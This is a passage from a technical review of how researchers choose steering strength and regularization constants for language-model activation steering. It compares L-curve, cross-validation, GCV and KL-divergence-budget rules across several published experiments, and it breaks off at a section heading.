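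On a real model, the whole bend in the L-curve can fall between two tested steering strengths. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that when a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia was steered with the mean-difference method, raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but cut the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. The concept score was still rising at a factor of 4, where the harmonic mean was 0.04 and the text no longer made sense. From these points alone, a reader could tell that the useful range ends somewhere above 0.2 but couldn't find the exact limit.

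Noise in the grades makes curvature harder to estimate than the grades themselves. The sweep in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) is fairly typical, with 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100 and 16 text openings that the model continues. A judge grades each sentence 0, 1 or 2, which is rescaled to 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the rescaled grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.1. The simplest measure of curvature takes three neighbouring averages, adds the outer two and subtracts twice the middle one. Its standard error is √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24. For the shortfalls at α = 4, 6 and 8 in the worked example, the true value is 0.28, which is only slightly larger than that standard error.

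Reducing the error to a tenth of the bend would take about 1,200 answers at each strength. A finer grid makes the bend harder to measure, since the same calculation for α = 5, 6 and 7 gives only 0.08. Kneedle is less sensitive to error because it compares averages directly instead of estimating curvature, but it still needs the whole sweep, including strengths at which the model has broken down. A corner rule therefore doesn't reduce the number of answers to generate and grade.

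### How researchers choose instead

No published steering method appears to set its strength at a knee or corner. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) comes closest, using the shape of the curve of behaviour against strength. For a trait related to power, the curve flattened at about α = −0.6 and peaked at 0.5. The method treats this interval as the steerable range and rescales it to −1 to 1, which makes vectors for different traits easier to compare. The ends of the range show where the behaviour stops responding, but the curve doesn't measure damage, so the text may deteriorate before that.

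*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses an elbow, found by eye, to choose the number of components in a nonlinear description of the hidden states, not the steering strength. The elbow lay between 15 and 25 components, and the study used 20. Results barely changed with 30 or 50, so the elbow did not need to be located precisely. Steering strength has to be chosen more carefully, as the Pythia sweep shows.

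Most other rules include a threshold that someone has to set. Raj allows a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the worst of three benchmarks, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval, and keeps α = 0 if no other strength qualifies. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) takes the strength at which the behaviour reaches half of its maximum, and tries 40% and then 30% if accuracy falls too far. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) repeatedly halves a range of strengths to reach a chosen level of coherence. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at α = 15 and goes down in steps of one until the output stops repeating itself, then uses the average over a set of validation examples as the strength for the test. This rule needs the least judgement from the user, but it ignores every kind of damage except repetition.

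### What the plot is good for

The trade-off plot is useful even if nobody computes a corner. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven types of question and plots a grade for fluency and format against how well the output matches the type. In five of the seven cases, as α increased, the match clearly improved at first while fluency stayed high, and fluency fell at large α. A user can see which strengths do extra damage for no extra effect, and discard them without deciding how much damage is acceptable. Researchers also use these plots to compare methods. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies one overall strength for each method and plots toxicity against MMLU accuracy and against perplexity.

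A default is also useful because many users have no budget in mind, and the results can depend heavily on the one they pick. Xenos and colleagues chose the strength with the largest effect among those whose output met a minimum quality grade. On a benchmark of seven emotions, raising the minimum from 75 to 90 out of 100 reduced the gain from mean-difference steering by 94 percentage points. Below about 70, the minimum made almost no difference. With a knee, the user doesn't have to choose a budget, and in the worked example none of the strengths Kneedle chose is too weak to matter or far past saturation. The user should compute the knee separately for each behaviour, though, because the best strength varies.

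Ending every sweep where cross-entropy levels off would make Kneedle's choice reproducible, since that ceiling doesn't depend on the list of strengths. But the ceiling is the loss of a model whose output no longer depends on its prompt, and measuring damage as a share of such a large loss makes moderate damage look small. If the ceiling in the worked example were 8 nats above the unsteered loss, Kneedle would pick α = 7.3. Steering at that strength raises the loss by about 1.05 nats, which nearly triples the perplexity. A user who takes the knee as a default should therefore read some of the output at that strength and at a few lower ones before settling on it.

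## What can cross-validation choose?

Cross-validation means judging a setting by how well it does on data not used to choose or fit it. A manual sweep with separate test prompts, such as AxBench's, applies this idea. Generalized cross-validation, or GCV, is a formula that estimates the error on unseen data without setting any data aside. Researchers can't use GCV to choose the strength of a fixed steering vector. They could use it to choose the ridge constant β when fitting the direction itself, but the β that predicts best often gives a direction that steers poorly.

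### Why the winner of a sweep looks too good

Every average grade in a sweep is partly luck, so picking the highest favours strengths that were lucky. If all the strengths on a grid were equally good and their average grades had independent errors, the highest grade would exceed the true value by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two strengths, 1.16 with five and 1.70 with 14.

AxBench uses five instructions to choose among 14 strengths. If half of the answers score 0 and the rest about 1, roughly as in the Eiffel Tower test, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average of five has a standard error of 0.22. The winner would then look 0.38 points better than it is, which is a lot on a scale where prompting scores 0.89. Averaging over 500 concepts wouldn't remove this bias, because it has the same sign for every concept. Scoring the winner on the other five instructions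 avoids the bias, and averaging over concepts removes the noise in those scores.

The bias is usually smaller than this calculation suggests. Researchers run the same prompts at every strength, so a hard prompt lowers all the averages without giving any strength an advantage. Some strengths are also so much worse than others that they can't get the best average by chance.

Cross-validation makes better use of ten prompts than a single split does. The researcher sets one prompt aside, finds the best strength on the other nine, records that strength's score on the prompt set aside, and repeats this for every prompt. The average of the ten scores estimates how well the whole procedure will do on a new prompt. The steering vector stays the same, so all ten rounds reuse the same 140 answers. Any two rounds share eight of their nine prompts, so if the chosen strength varies widely between rounds,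 ten prompts are too few to choose it.

### Held-out prompts in practice

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy. They compared a mean-difference vector built for this purpose with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge. In each of 300 philosophical questions, a user states an opinion, and the score is the log-odds of the answer that agrees with it. They tuned on half of the questions and tested on the other half. All the vectors had length one, and the steering coefficients they tried ranged from −5000 to 5000 on Gemma but only from −500 to 500 on Qwen, whose hidden states are shorter.

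For each vector, the study picked the strength whose effect differed most from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength. It repeated this on five tuning splits and kept the strength chosen most often. Comparing against random vectors discounts changes that adding any vector of that strength would cause. For example, random vectors at a strength of 200 lowered Qwen's log-odds of agreeing by 0.76 on average. At the chosen strengths, the vectors for three critical roles had on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

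The tuning and test questions weren't fully separate, since 12% to 15% of the questions in each test also appeared in the tuning half of another split. This probably didn't affect the main result much, because the grid had only eight nonzero strengths and all three critical roles ended up with the same strength on each model (2000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen).

A bigger problem is that the rule for choosing a strength didn't account for damage. For a Pacifist role on Qwen, it led to a strength of 500, at which the model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Kelkar and colleagues left that result out of their main comparison. Testing on held-out prompts guards against strengths that score well by chance, but it doesn't guard against damaging ones if the score fails to penalise broken text.

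Using the same prompts to build the vector and choose its strength creates another kind of overlap. A vector tends to work better on the prompts it was built from, so a strength tuned on them to move the model to a particular target will probably be too low for new prompts.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, avoid this by working in two stages. They steer three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters towards the average values of people in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, taken from the World Values Survey. They build a first vector from 180 two-option dilemmas and use another 120 to choose the α between 0 and 0.6 that brings the model closest to the target country on a two-dimensional map of values. Then they rebuild the vector from all 300 dilemmas, keep the chosen α and test it on 300 new ones.

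This usually worked. With a detailed description of an Indian person in the prompt, steering at α = 0.35 brought Qwen to a distance of 0.63 from India, compared with 2.40 for the prompt alone. It failed for Gemma and Denmark. The prompt alone gave a distance of 1.19, but adding the vector at its chosen strength of 0.06 increased it to 1.63. Another vector, built with the same prompt in place, had a chosen strength of 0.54 and increased it to 2.09. The grid included α = 0, which means using the prompt alone, so selecting on the held-out dilemmas gave the wrong strength both times. The map uses ten survey questions, which leaves only about 12 held-out dilemmas for each, and a distance calculated from so few is noisy.

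Dang and colleagues accounted for damage only through the upper limit on α, which they set partly because perplexity rose at higher strengths. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Gemma scored 60.8% by default, 56.2% with the detailed prompt and about 53% with the prompt and steering together.

The grid also limits what validation can find. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate vector for each request and chooses its strength from 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Llama 3 kept improving as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4, so its best strength may lie beyond the end of the grid. Qwen 2.5 was stable only between 2 and 3, scoring near zero at 1.5 and deteriorating sharply above 3. A strength tuned on Llama would therefore probably damage Qwen. When the best strength is the last one on the grid, researchers should extend the grid before trusting the choice.

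### The GCV formula

GCV comes from a shortcut for leaving out one data point at a time. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the fit is their average, 3. The errors are −2, −1 and 3. These errors understate the error on new data because each number helped determine the average. Without the 6, the average is 1.5, which misses the 6 by 4.5. Leaving out the 1 gives an error of −3, and leaving out the 2 gives an error of −1.5.

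There is no need to repeat the fit each time. The error on a left-out point equals its ordinary error divided by one minus the point's weight in its own prediction. In the example every weight is 1/3, and 3/(1 − 1/3) = 4.5. The same shortcut holds for ridge regression and Tikhonov regularization, where every prediction is a weighted sum of the data. If b is the list of data and the matrix S holds the weights, the predictions are Sb. GCV replaces each point's own weight with the average of these weights, which leads to

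GCV = ‖(I − S)b‖² / [trace(I − S)]²

where I is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is the total squared error on the data used for the fit. A more flexible fit makes the numerator smaller, but it also shrinks the denominator, so following the data closely only pays if it reduces the error enough. In the example, GCV is 14/2² = 3.5. Multiplied by the number of points, this is 10.5, the average of the squared left-out errors.

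In Tikhonov regularization, the trace of S is the sum of the filter factors, so a single matrix decomposition is enough to calculate GCV for every penalty weight λ, as Chung and colleagues show. The user picks the λ with the lowest GCV. In the two-channel example with data of 1.01 and 0.04, this is λ = 0.0015, which lies between the best value, about 0.0003, and the corner of the L-curve, about 0.0035. But GCV changes by less than 0.2% between λ = 0 and its minimum, so with real data a little noise could move the chosen λ a long way.

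### Why it can't choose the strength

In the linear steering problem, the only "data point" is b, the change in the readout that the user wants. The matrix S then has a single entry, the filter factor f = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + λ), and the formula becomes

GCV = (1 − f)²b² / (1 − f)² = b²

With b = 2, GCV is 4 for every positive λ, so it gives no reason to prefer one strength to another.

If several readouts were steered at once, the cross-validation error would have a minimum, but it wouldn't mean anything. Suppose again that the user wants to raise honesty by 1 and leave politeness unchanged. Holding out politeness would test whether the wanted change in honesty predicts the wanted change in politeness. The user chose both numbers, so neither is a noisy measurement of anything. Cross-validation needs measured data that a good fit should be able to predict.

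GCV might still have a minor use in a sweep. A researcher could fit a smooth curve to the average grades and use GCV to choose how smooth it is, so that a high grade due to chance at one strength counts for less. However, the grades at different strengths would need independent errors, which means using different prompts for each strength. That would bring back the prompt-to-prompt noise that researchers avoid by using the same prompts at every strength.

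### Tokens from the same text

A readout fitted from data predicts whether a text shows the behaviour. A single text of 100 tokens gives 100 hidden states at a layer, but neighbouring hidden states resemble each other, so they are not 100 independent examples. If cross-validation leaves out one hidden state, many near-copies of it remain in the data.

The average of 1, 2 and 6 shows what goes wrong. Including each number twice adds no information, but GCV multiplied by the number of points falls from 10.5 to 6.7, because when one 6 is left out, the other still pulls the average towards it. Leaving out both copies together gives 10.5 again.

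Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, analysed this problem for fits with many unknowns. GCV becomes exact for independent examples as the numbers of examples and unknowns grow together, which is reassuring for hidden states with thousands of entries. But it misestimates the error on new data when the examples are strongly correlated. Corrections that others had proposed also failed in the paper's simulations, with some estimates too low and others too high.

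A corrected formula exists, but it requires the noise in the labels to have the same correlations as the examples. Hidden states probably don't meet this condition. All the tokens in a text share one label, so a wrong label is wrong for all of them, while their hidden states differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one hidden state per text or by holding out whole texts in cross-validation.

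Even separate texts may not be independent. TruthfulQA has about seven reference answers to each question, and they share the question's wording. If some answers to a question are in the fitting data and others are in the test data, the test is too easy. Splitting the data by question solves this.

### Choosing the ridge constant

When a researcher fits a readout by ridge regression on independent texts, GCV has everything it needs. With one hidden state per row in the matrix X and the constant written as β, the weights are

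S = X(XᵀX + βI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and one decomposition of X gives the GCV value for every β.

Researchers who currently tune β tend to use held-out data instead. *RAPTOR* fits a logistic probe, whose predictions aren't weighted sums of the labels, so the formula wouldn't apply exactly. It fits the probe on about 64% of the texts, chooses β by accuracy on another 16% and tests on the remaining 20%. Before testing, it refits the probe on the first two parts together and scales β down in proportion, because its loss is an average over examples and more examples need less regularization.

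Tuning β in this way improved detection. Across six models and six datasets, *RAPTOR* classified 86.6% of the test texts correctly at the best layer, about three percentage points more than with a preset β and four more than with the mean difference. The direction also changed less than with the preset β when a random fifth of the examples was dropped, though the mean difference changed least on average. But according to the study, a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily provide a reliable direction for steering.

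### The best detector can be a poor steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two aims are. They used three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and started from two quantities. One is the mean difference, written Δμ. The other is Σ, the covariance of the hidden states within each group of texts, which records how much they vary when the concept stays the same. Together they define a family of directions:

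v(β) = (Σ + βI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length one

When β is very large, Σ hardly matters and v is the mean difference. As β shrinks, v gives less weight to directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. A ridge regression that predicts a label of 1 or 0 from the hidden state gives the same family of directions, apart from the scale of β, so GCV could be used to choose among them.

Two made-up entries of a hidden state show why the choice matters. Suppose the concept raises entry A by 2 on average and entry B by 0.2, with standard deviations within each group of 2 for A and 0.1 for B. Entry B is the better detector because its shift is twice its standard deviation, while A's shift only equals its standard deviation. With β = 0, v therefore points almost entirely along B. But the two groups differ mainly in A, so v has a cosine of only 0.12 with the mean difference, and a push along v hardly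 moves a hidden state from one group towards the other.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of β plus the mean difference itself. They expressed β in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry of the hidden state. This makes values comparable across models, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. They measured detection by the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they set each direction's strength so that all directions caused the same KL divergence on neutral text.

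The concepts were truthfulness, using questions from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model was to produce the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near β = τ, where the chance of a correct ranking was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at much larger values of β, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at β = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference.

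The results for sentiment were weaker. The best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But the detector's texts contained the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment on both tasks with matching texts for detection and steering. For truthfulness, this meant removing an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The researchers chose the "best β" on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other.

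| Concept and model | β = τ, original texts | β = τ, matched texts | Best β, original texts | Best β, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

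With matched texts, the sentiment detectors at β = τ steered much worse than the mean difference, and intermediate directions kept their advantage only on Qwen. For truthfulness on Gemma, however, the detector steered better than the mean difference, mainly because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. The best β was still larger for steering than for detection in all six cases, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the original experiment was repeated at ten layers of each model.

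Geometry explains much of the gap. The directions that detected best had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on KL divergence allowed steering along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was too little to compensate. In all six cases, the cosine multiplied by the allowed strength predicted which direction in the family would steer best.

A third experiment comes closest to testing cross-validation itself. Sadeghi and Becker used cross-validation to choose the β whose direction best detected questions that a model couldn't answer, then steered with that direction to make the model say "I don't know" more often. They measured the effect on wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again. On Llama, steering turned 32% of these into "I don't know", compared with 44% for the mean difference. On Qwen the figures were 28% and 30%, and on Gemma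 both were 18%. The chosen β was also unstable, since for each model it was 3τ in at least one half of the data but could be as high as 32τ in the other.

A rule that minimises prediction error can therefore select a poor steering direction. The birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues also suggests this, since the direction that fitted their data best had no effect on the model's answers. GCV would have this weakness even if it estimated the prediction error perfectly.

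### Choosing β by its effect

If the aim is to steer, the researcher should choose β by comparing steering effects on held-out prompts at an equal side effect, which requires another sweep. Sadeghi and Becker measured 14 directions at six strengths each, or 84 settings for every model and concept. Each setting took relatively little compute because they calculated the effects from the model's probabilities, without generating text or using a judge.

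They also handled near-ties sensibly, treating every β whose result lay within one standard error of the best as equally good. They calculated that error from differences on the same prompts, which removes the variation between prompts. In one run, the steering effects at 100τ and at the mean difference differed by 0.0003, with a standard error of 0.0063, so there was no reason to prefer either. The same rule would suit a sweep over α. Among the strengths within one standard error of the best, the user could take the weakest, which will normally do the least damage.

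The mean difference is a reasonable default for anyone who doesn't want to run this sweep. It has no ridge constant to choose, and with matched texts, only two of the six combinations clearly gained from any other β. In one of those two, the gain was mostly because the mean difference was weak.

GCV suits problems where the goal is prediction. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression to fit a map between two models' hidden states, so that they could transfer a steering vector from one model to the other. They used 8,000 neutral sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, and chose the ridge constant on held-out sentences. GCV could have replaced the held-out sentences only if it left out both versions of a sentence together. Predicting neutral text well didn't guarantee good steering. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral sentences but only 13% to 47% on texts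 about the concepts, and steering with the transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the target model's own.

None of these experiments used GCV, so we don't know whether it would pick a β near τ, as detection on held-out data did, or how well the resulting direction would steer. The evidence against choosing β by prediction comes mostly from very weak steering. Sadeghi and Becker's limit on the divergence was 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, which the mean difference reached on Llama and Qwen at a relative strength of 0.1. Larger constants still steered best at four times that divergence, or roughly twice the strength. Both strengths are below those that visibly changed the Eiffel Tower Llama's writing, and nobody has yet compared the directions in this family at strengths that high.

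## Can a noise level or a divergence budget set the strength?

Unlike the L-curve and cross-validation, the discrepancy principle requires an estimate of how noisy the data are. Steering has no obvious noise level, but several researchers already use a similar rule. They choose the largest strength α that keeps the KL divergence from the unsteered model within a budget ε, using a short formula to convert ε into α. Researchers still have to choose ε, and measured noise is a poor basis for that choice.

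### The discrepancy principle

Noisy data don't fit even the true solution exactly. If the noise has size δ, the true x has a misfit ‖Ax − b‖ of δ, so a solution with a much smaller misfit must be following the noise. Morozov's rule is to regularize until the misfit is about as large as the noise. Kirisits and colleagues define it as taking the largest penalty weight λ for which

‖Ax_λ − b‖ ≤ τδ

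where x_λ is the Tikhonov solution for that λ and τ is a safety factor greater than 1.

In the earlier two-channel example, the noise levels were 0.01 and 0.03, so δ = √(0.01² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.032. Because the rule uses this known noise level, it gives λ = 0.0004 without a safety factor (τ = 1), which is much closer to the best value of about 0.0003 than the values from generalized cross-validation or the L-curve.

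The safety factor τ guards against underestimating the noise level δ. If the user thought δ was half its true size, the rule would return λ = 0.00007 and estimate the weak channel at 2.4, compared with its true value of 1. But the factor can also remove real signal. With the correct δ, the estimate falls from 0.84 at τ = 1 to 0.21 at τ = 1.2 and 0.02 at τ = 1.5. This example is extreme because it has only two measurements, but users have to choose τ in real problems too.

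### Limiting the disturbance instead of the misfit

Applied literally to steering, Morozov's rule would limit the missing part of the behaviour and select the weakest push that meets the limit. The rule in use for steering limits the other quantity:

choose the largest α for which KL(p₀ ‖ p_α) ≤ ε

Morozov's rule and a divergence budget limit different things, although in both the user takes the largest parameter that stays within the limit. In Morozov's rule that parameter is λ, and a larger λ means weaker steering. In a divergence budget it is α, and a larger α means stronger steering. Under Morozov's rule, the user fixes how closely the solution must fit and takes the smallest solution that fits that well. Under a divergence budget, the user fixes how much steering may disturb the model and gets as much effect as possible within that limit. The budget is Ivanov's form, with KL divergence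 as the measure of size.

The budget therefore depends only on how much disturbance the user will accept, not on a noise level. When the model is perfectly trained, this rule is the same as the limit on cross-entropy that Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggested.

### From a budget to a strength

For a small push, adding αv changes the score of each token by about αu, where u is the rate at which that token's score responds to v. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, u was the log-odds M plus a constant, and the divergence was about ½Var(M)α². The same expansion works for a real model:

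KL ≈ ½α² Var(u)

The variance uses the unsteered probabilities as weights. The divergence has no linear term in α because it is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative on either side.

To express this through v, let the matrix J hold the derivatives of all the scores with respect to the hidden state, so that u = Jv. The variance is then vᵀFv, with

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p is the list of unsteered probabilities. F is the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how quickly the predictions change when the hidden state moves in a given direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, use the resulting formula to explain why they match directions by divergence:

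KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

Setting this equal to the budget gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

With ε = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.002, the strength is √(0.2/0.002) = 10.

You can estimate vᵀFv from one small trial without computing F, which would have almost 17 million entries for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If steering at α = 1 causes an average divergence of 0.001 nats, then vᵀFv is 0.002.

The formula also accounts for the length of v, without which α has no meaning. Doubling that length quadruples vᵀFv and halves α, so the push αv stays the same. In the earlier three-token example, a budget of 0.1 gives α = 0.358, and the exact divergence at that strength is 0.1006, so the approximation is good at this size. A real model could deviate more because its later layers are nonlinear, but Luo and colleagues report that the quadratic law held in all 12 of their fits.

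### A cap for shorter reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, often far more than the problem needs. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steer such models towards brevity. For each of 50 questions, they take the hidden state at the end of a terse solution by GPT-4o and subtract the hidden state at the end of the model's own, wordier solution. They average these differences to get the steering vector, which they add at every generated token.

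They wanted a limit that would hold for larger pushes too, so they replaced the approximation with an upper bound. It needs two numbers. The sensitivity a is the length of u, or how far the whole list of scores moves per unit of strength. The curvature L limits how fast that response can change as the push grows. The scores then move by at most aα + ½Lα², and the divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared distance:

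KL ≤ ¼(aα + ½Lα²)²

Azizi and colleagues expand the bound, drop the highest power of α, solve the remaining cubic equation and reduce the answer by a small safety factor. For a = L = 1 and their budget of ε = 0.001, the cubic gives 0.0614 and the safety factor lowers it to about 0.060. The cubic isn't necessary, because the bound equals ε when aα + ½Lα² = 2√ε, a quadratic equation whose solution is also 0.0614. With no curvature, the cap would be 2√ε/a, or 0.063.

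The steered models wrote much less and were about as accurate:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8%, 89.0% | 3,984, 1,543 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6%, 88.6% | 1,080, 536 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH500 | 89.2%, 89.2% | 3,554, 2,353 | 34% |
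| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 89.1%, 89.3% | 2,610, 850 | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8%, 94.2% | 4,508, 2,222 | 51% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5%, 96.4% | 1,530, 830 | 46% |

GSM8K consists of school word problems. MATH500 has 500 harder competition problems, so a difference of 0.4 points is two problems. A real loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. On the Qwen model, a prompt asking for very short drafts came fairly close, using 1,852 tokens and scoring 88.2% on MATH500.

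Azizi and colleagues used strengths of 0.275 for the Qwen model, 0.46 for the LLaMA model and 0.50 for QwQ. They say that they based these values on the cap, but they report neither a nor L, so nobody can directly check whether the strengths obey it. Since the cap is at most 2√ε/a, the strengths can obey it only if the sensitivity a is no more than 0.23, 0.14 and 0.13 respectively.

Numbers that small would mean that steering moves the full list of more than 100,000 scores by a total distance of at most 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens could change by at most 9%. Such a slight change could possibly remove 61% of the text, because small shifts add up over thousands of tokens, but that would be surprising. So the actual divergence may well have been above 0.001, and measuring it would have been easy.

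The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the proof. Azizi and colleagues estimate a as the median over 50 hidden states, so about half of those states are more sensitive than the value in the formula. The proof also assumes a steering vector of length one, whereas the method adds the raw mean difference. This doesn't matter if they measured a and L with the same raw vector, but if they used a unit-length vector for those measurements, the steering step would be many times too long.

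Where the bound does hold, it can be far too strict, because a counts every token equally while vᵀFv weights tokens by their probability. Suppose the responses of 100,000 scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, regardless of how probable each token is. Then a is about 316, and the cap for ε = 0.001 is 0.0002. The Fisher formula gives a cap of 0.045, over 200 times as high.

Azizi and colleagues swept the strength from 0 to 0.5 for the Qwen model on MATH500. Accuracy began to fall near the value they had calculated, and the drop was significant by 0.5. This supports their value, but the agreement depends on their having set the budget ε to 0.001, a choice they don't explain. The strength grows roughly with the square root of ε, so a budget of 0.004 would have given about 0.55.

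### Searching for the strength on neutral text

Luo and colleagues measure the divergence instead of bounding it. They wanted to know whether a steering vector does more than an arbitrary push, and a fair comparison requires both to disturb the model equally. For each direction, they search for a strength that gives an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. The search uses no behaviour scores. Because strength scales roughly with the square root of divergence, the strongest setting in that range is only about 11% stronger than the weakest.

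A poor vector can use up the whole divergence budget and achieve little, because vectors with equal divergence can have different effects. On Qwen3 14B, the mean-difference vector for resisting sycophancy raised the average gap in score between two possible answers by 4.23. Random directions with the same divergence raised it by 1.12 on average, and the reversed vector lowered it by 3.90.

The effect per square root of divergence also varied with the size of the push. Luo and colleagues call a matched divergence "an operating point rather than a dose" and warn against predicting results at one budget from results at another. A budget sets the strength, but the user still has to measure the effect of steering at that strength.

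### A limit at each token

A budget measured on neutral text sets the same strength for every input. *Neural Procedural Memory* instead applies the limit to the text the model is writing. It steers agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, using vectors built from earlier successes and failures at similar tasks. It picks the strength from a list of candidates, but the description of this rule doesn't give a value for the limit, ε.

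The formula treats each token separately, but the strength may be set only once, because the timing results list the trial of different strengths as a single phase. That phase takes 130 milliseconds, about twice as long as reading the prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the method raised the average score over four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while a fixed mean-difference vector lowered it to 22.8. The two methods use different vectors as well as different strengths, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the limit contributed.

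*Neural Procedural Memory* describes its rule as a simplified version of one by Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. The two nearly do the opposite. At each token, Dynamic Activation Composition computes the predictions without steering and with a trial strength of 2. It keeps only the most probable tokens from each, calculates the divergence between the two sets of predictions and uses that number as the strength:

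α = min(KL at the trial strength, 2)

A larger divergence leads to stronger steering. Scalena and colleagues reason that once a text is in Italian, steering towards Italian hardly changes the next token, so the steering can stop.

We can use the quadratic law to see how much the two rules differ. If we ignore the restriction to probable tokens, the divergence at the trial strength is 2vᵀFv.

| vᵀFv at this token | α with a budget of 0.1 | Divergence | α with Dynamic Activation Composition | Divergence |
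|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.0 | about 2 |

A divergence budget weakens steering where the vector changes the model's predictions most, while Dynamic Activation Composition strengthens it there. Which is better depends on why the divergence is large. The vector may be adding a behaviour that was missing, or it may be damaging a prediction that was fine. The divergence alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

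Scalena and colleagues tested their rule only on Mistral 7B, steering towards a language and towards unsafe or informal answers at the same time. In most cases the rule gave the best balance between the desired properties and perplexity, and the strength it set usually fell sharply after the first few tokens.

The rule still depends on the length of the vector. Doubling v quadruples the trial divergence, which quadruples α, so below the maximum the push becomes eight times as long. This complicates a later comparison in *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), which found that steering only the first one or five positions on OLMo 3 7B was competitive with Dynamic Activation Composition. The latter sometimes controlled the behaviour better but didn't consistently preserve ability as well. Zhu and Zhu kept the original method's maximum of 2, but they rescale their directions to length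 one, while Scalena and colleagues use raw mean differences, so the same maximum may have allowed a very different push.

### How large should the budget be?

The budgets of 0.001 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 100, so for the same model and vector they imply strengths that differ by a factor of ten. If vᵀFv = 0.002, the strength is 1 for the smaller budget and 10 for the larger. Many sweeps test a range of strengths about this wide.

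The formula still requires a choice, but of ε instead of α. This helps because a nat, unlike a unit of α, means the same thing in every model, so a researcher who finds that 0.02 nats works well on one model has a sensible first guess for the next. The comparison isn't exact, because the divergence depends on the texts and on how many tokens the average covers, as Luo and colleagues note about their own budget. A model that is nearly certain of its next token will also show little divergence even when its scores change a lot.

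We can convert these budgets roughly into relative strengths. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, mean differences at a relative strength of 0.1 caused a divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats on Llama and Qwen. By the square-root law, a budget of 0.001 nats would allow a relative strength of 0.06 to 0.09, and a budget of 0.1 nats would allow 0.6 to 0.9. The useful range in the Eiffel Tower experiment was about 0.33 to 0.67.

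Luo and colleagues' results suggest that 0.1 nats is not a dangerous budget, although the conversion implies that it is. Three people rated 1,368 short responses, most from models steered at that divergence, and judged all but one coherent. The vectors and models differ, and the responses had at most 64 tokens. Still, the conversion is best used to choose where to start testing.

### Can measured noise supply the limit?

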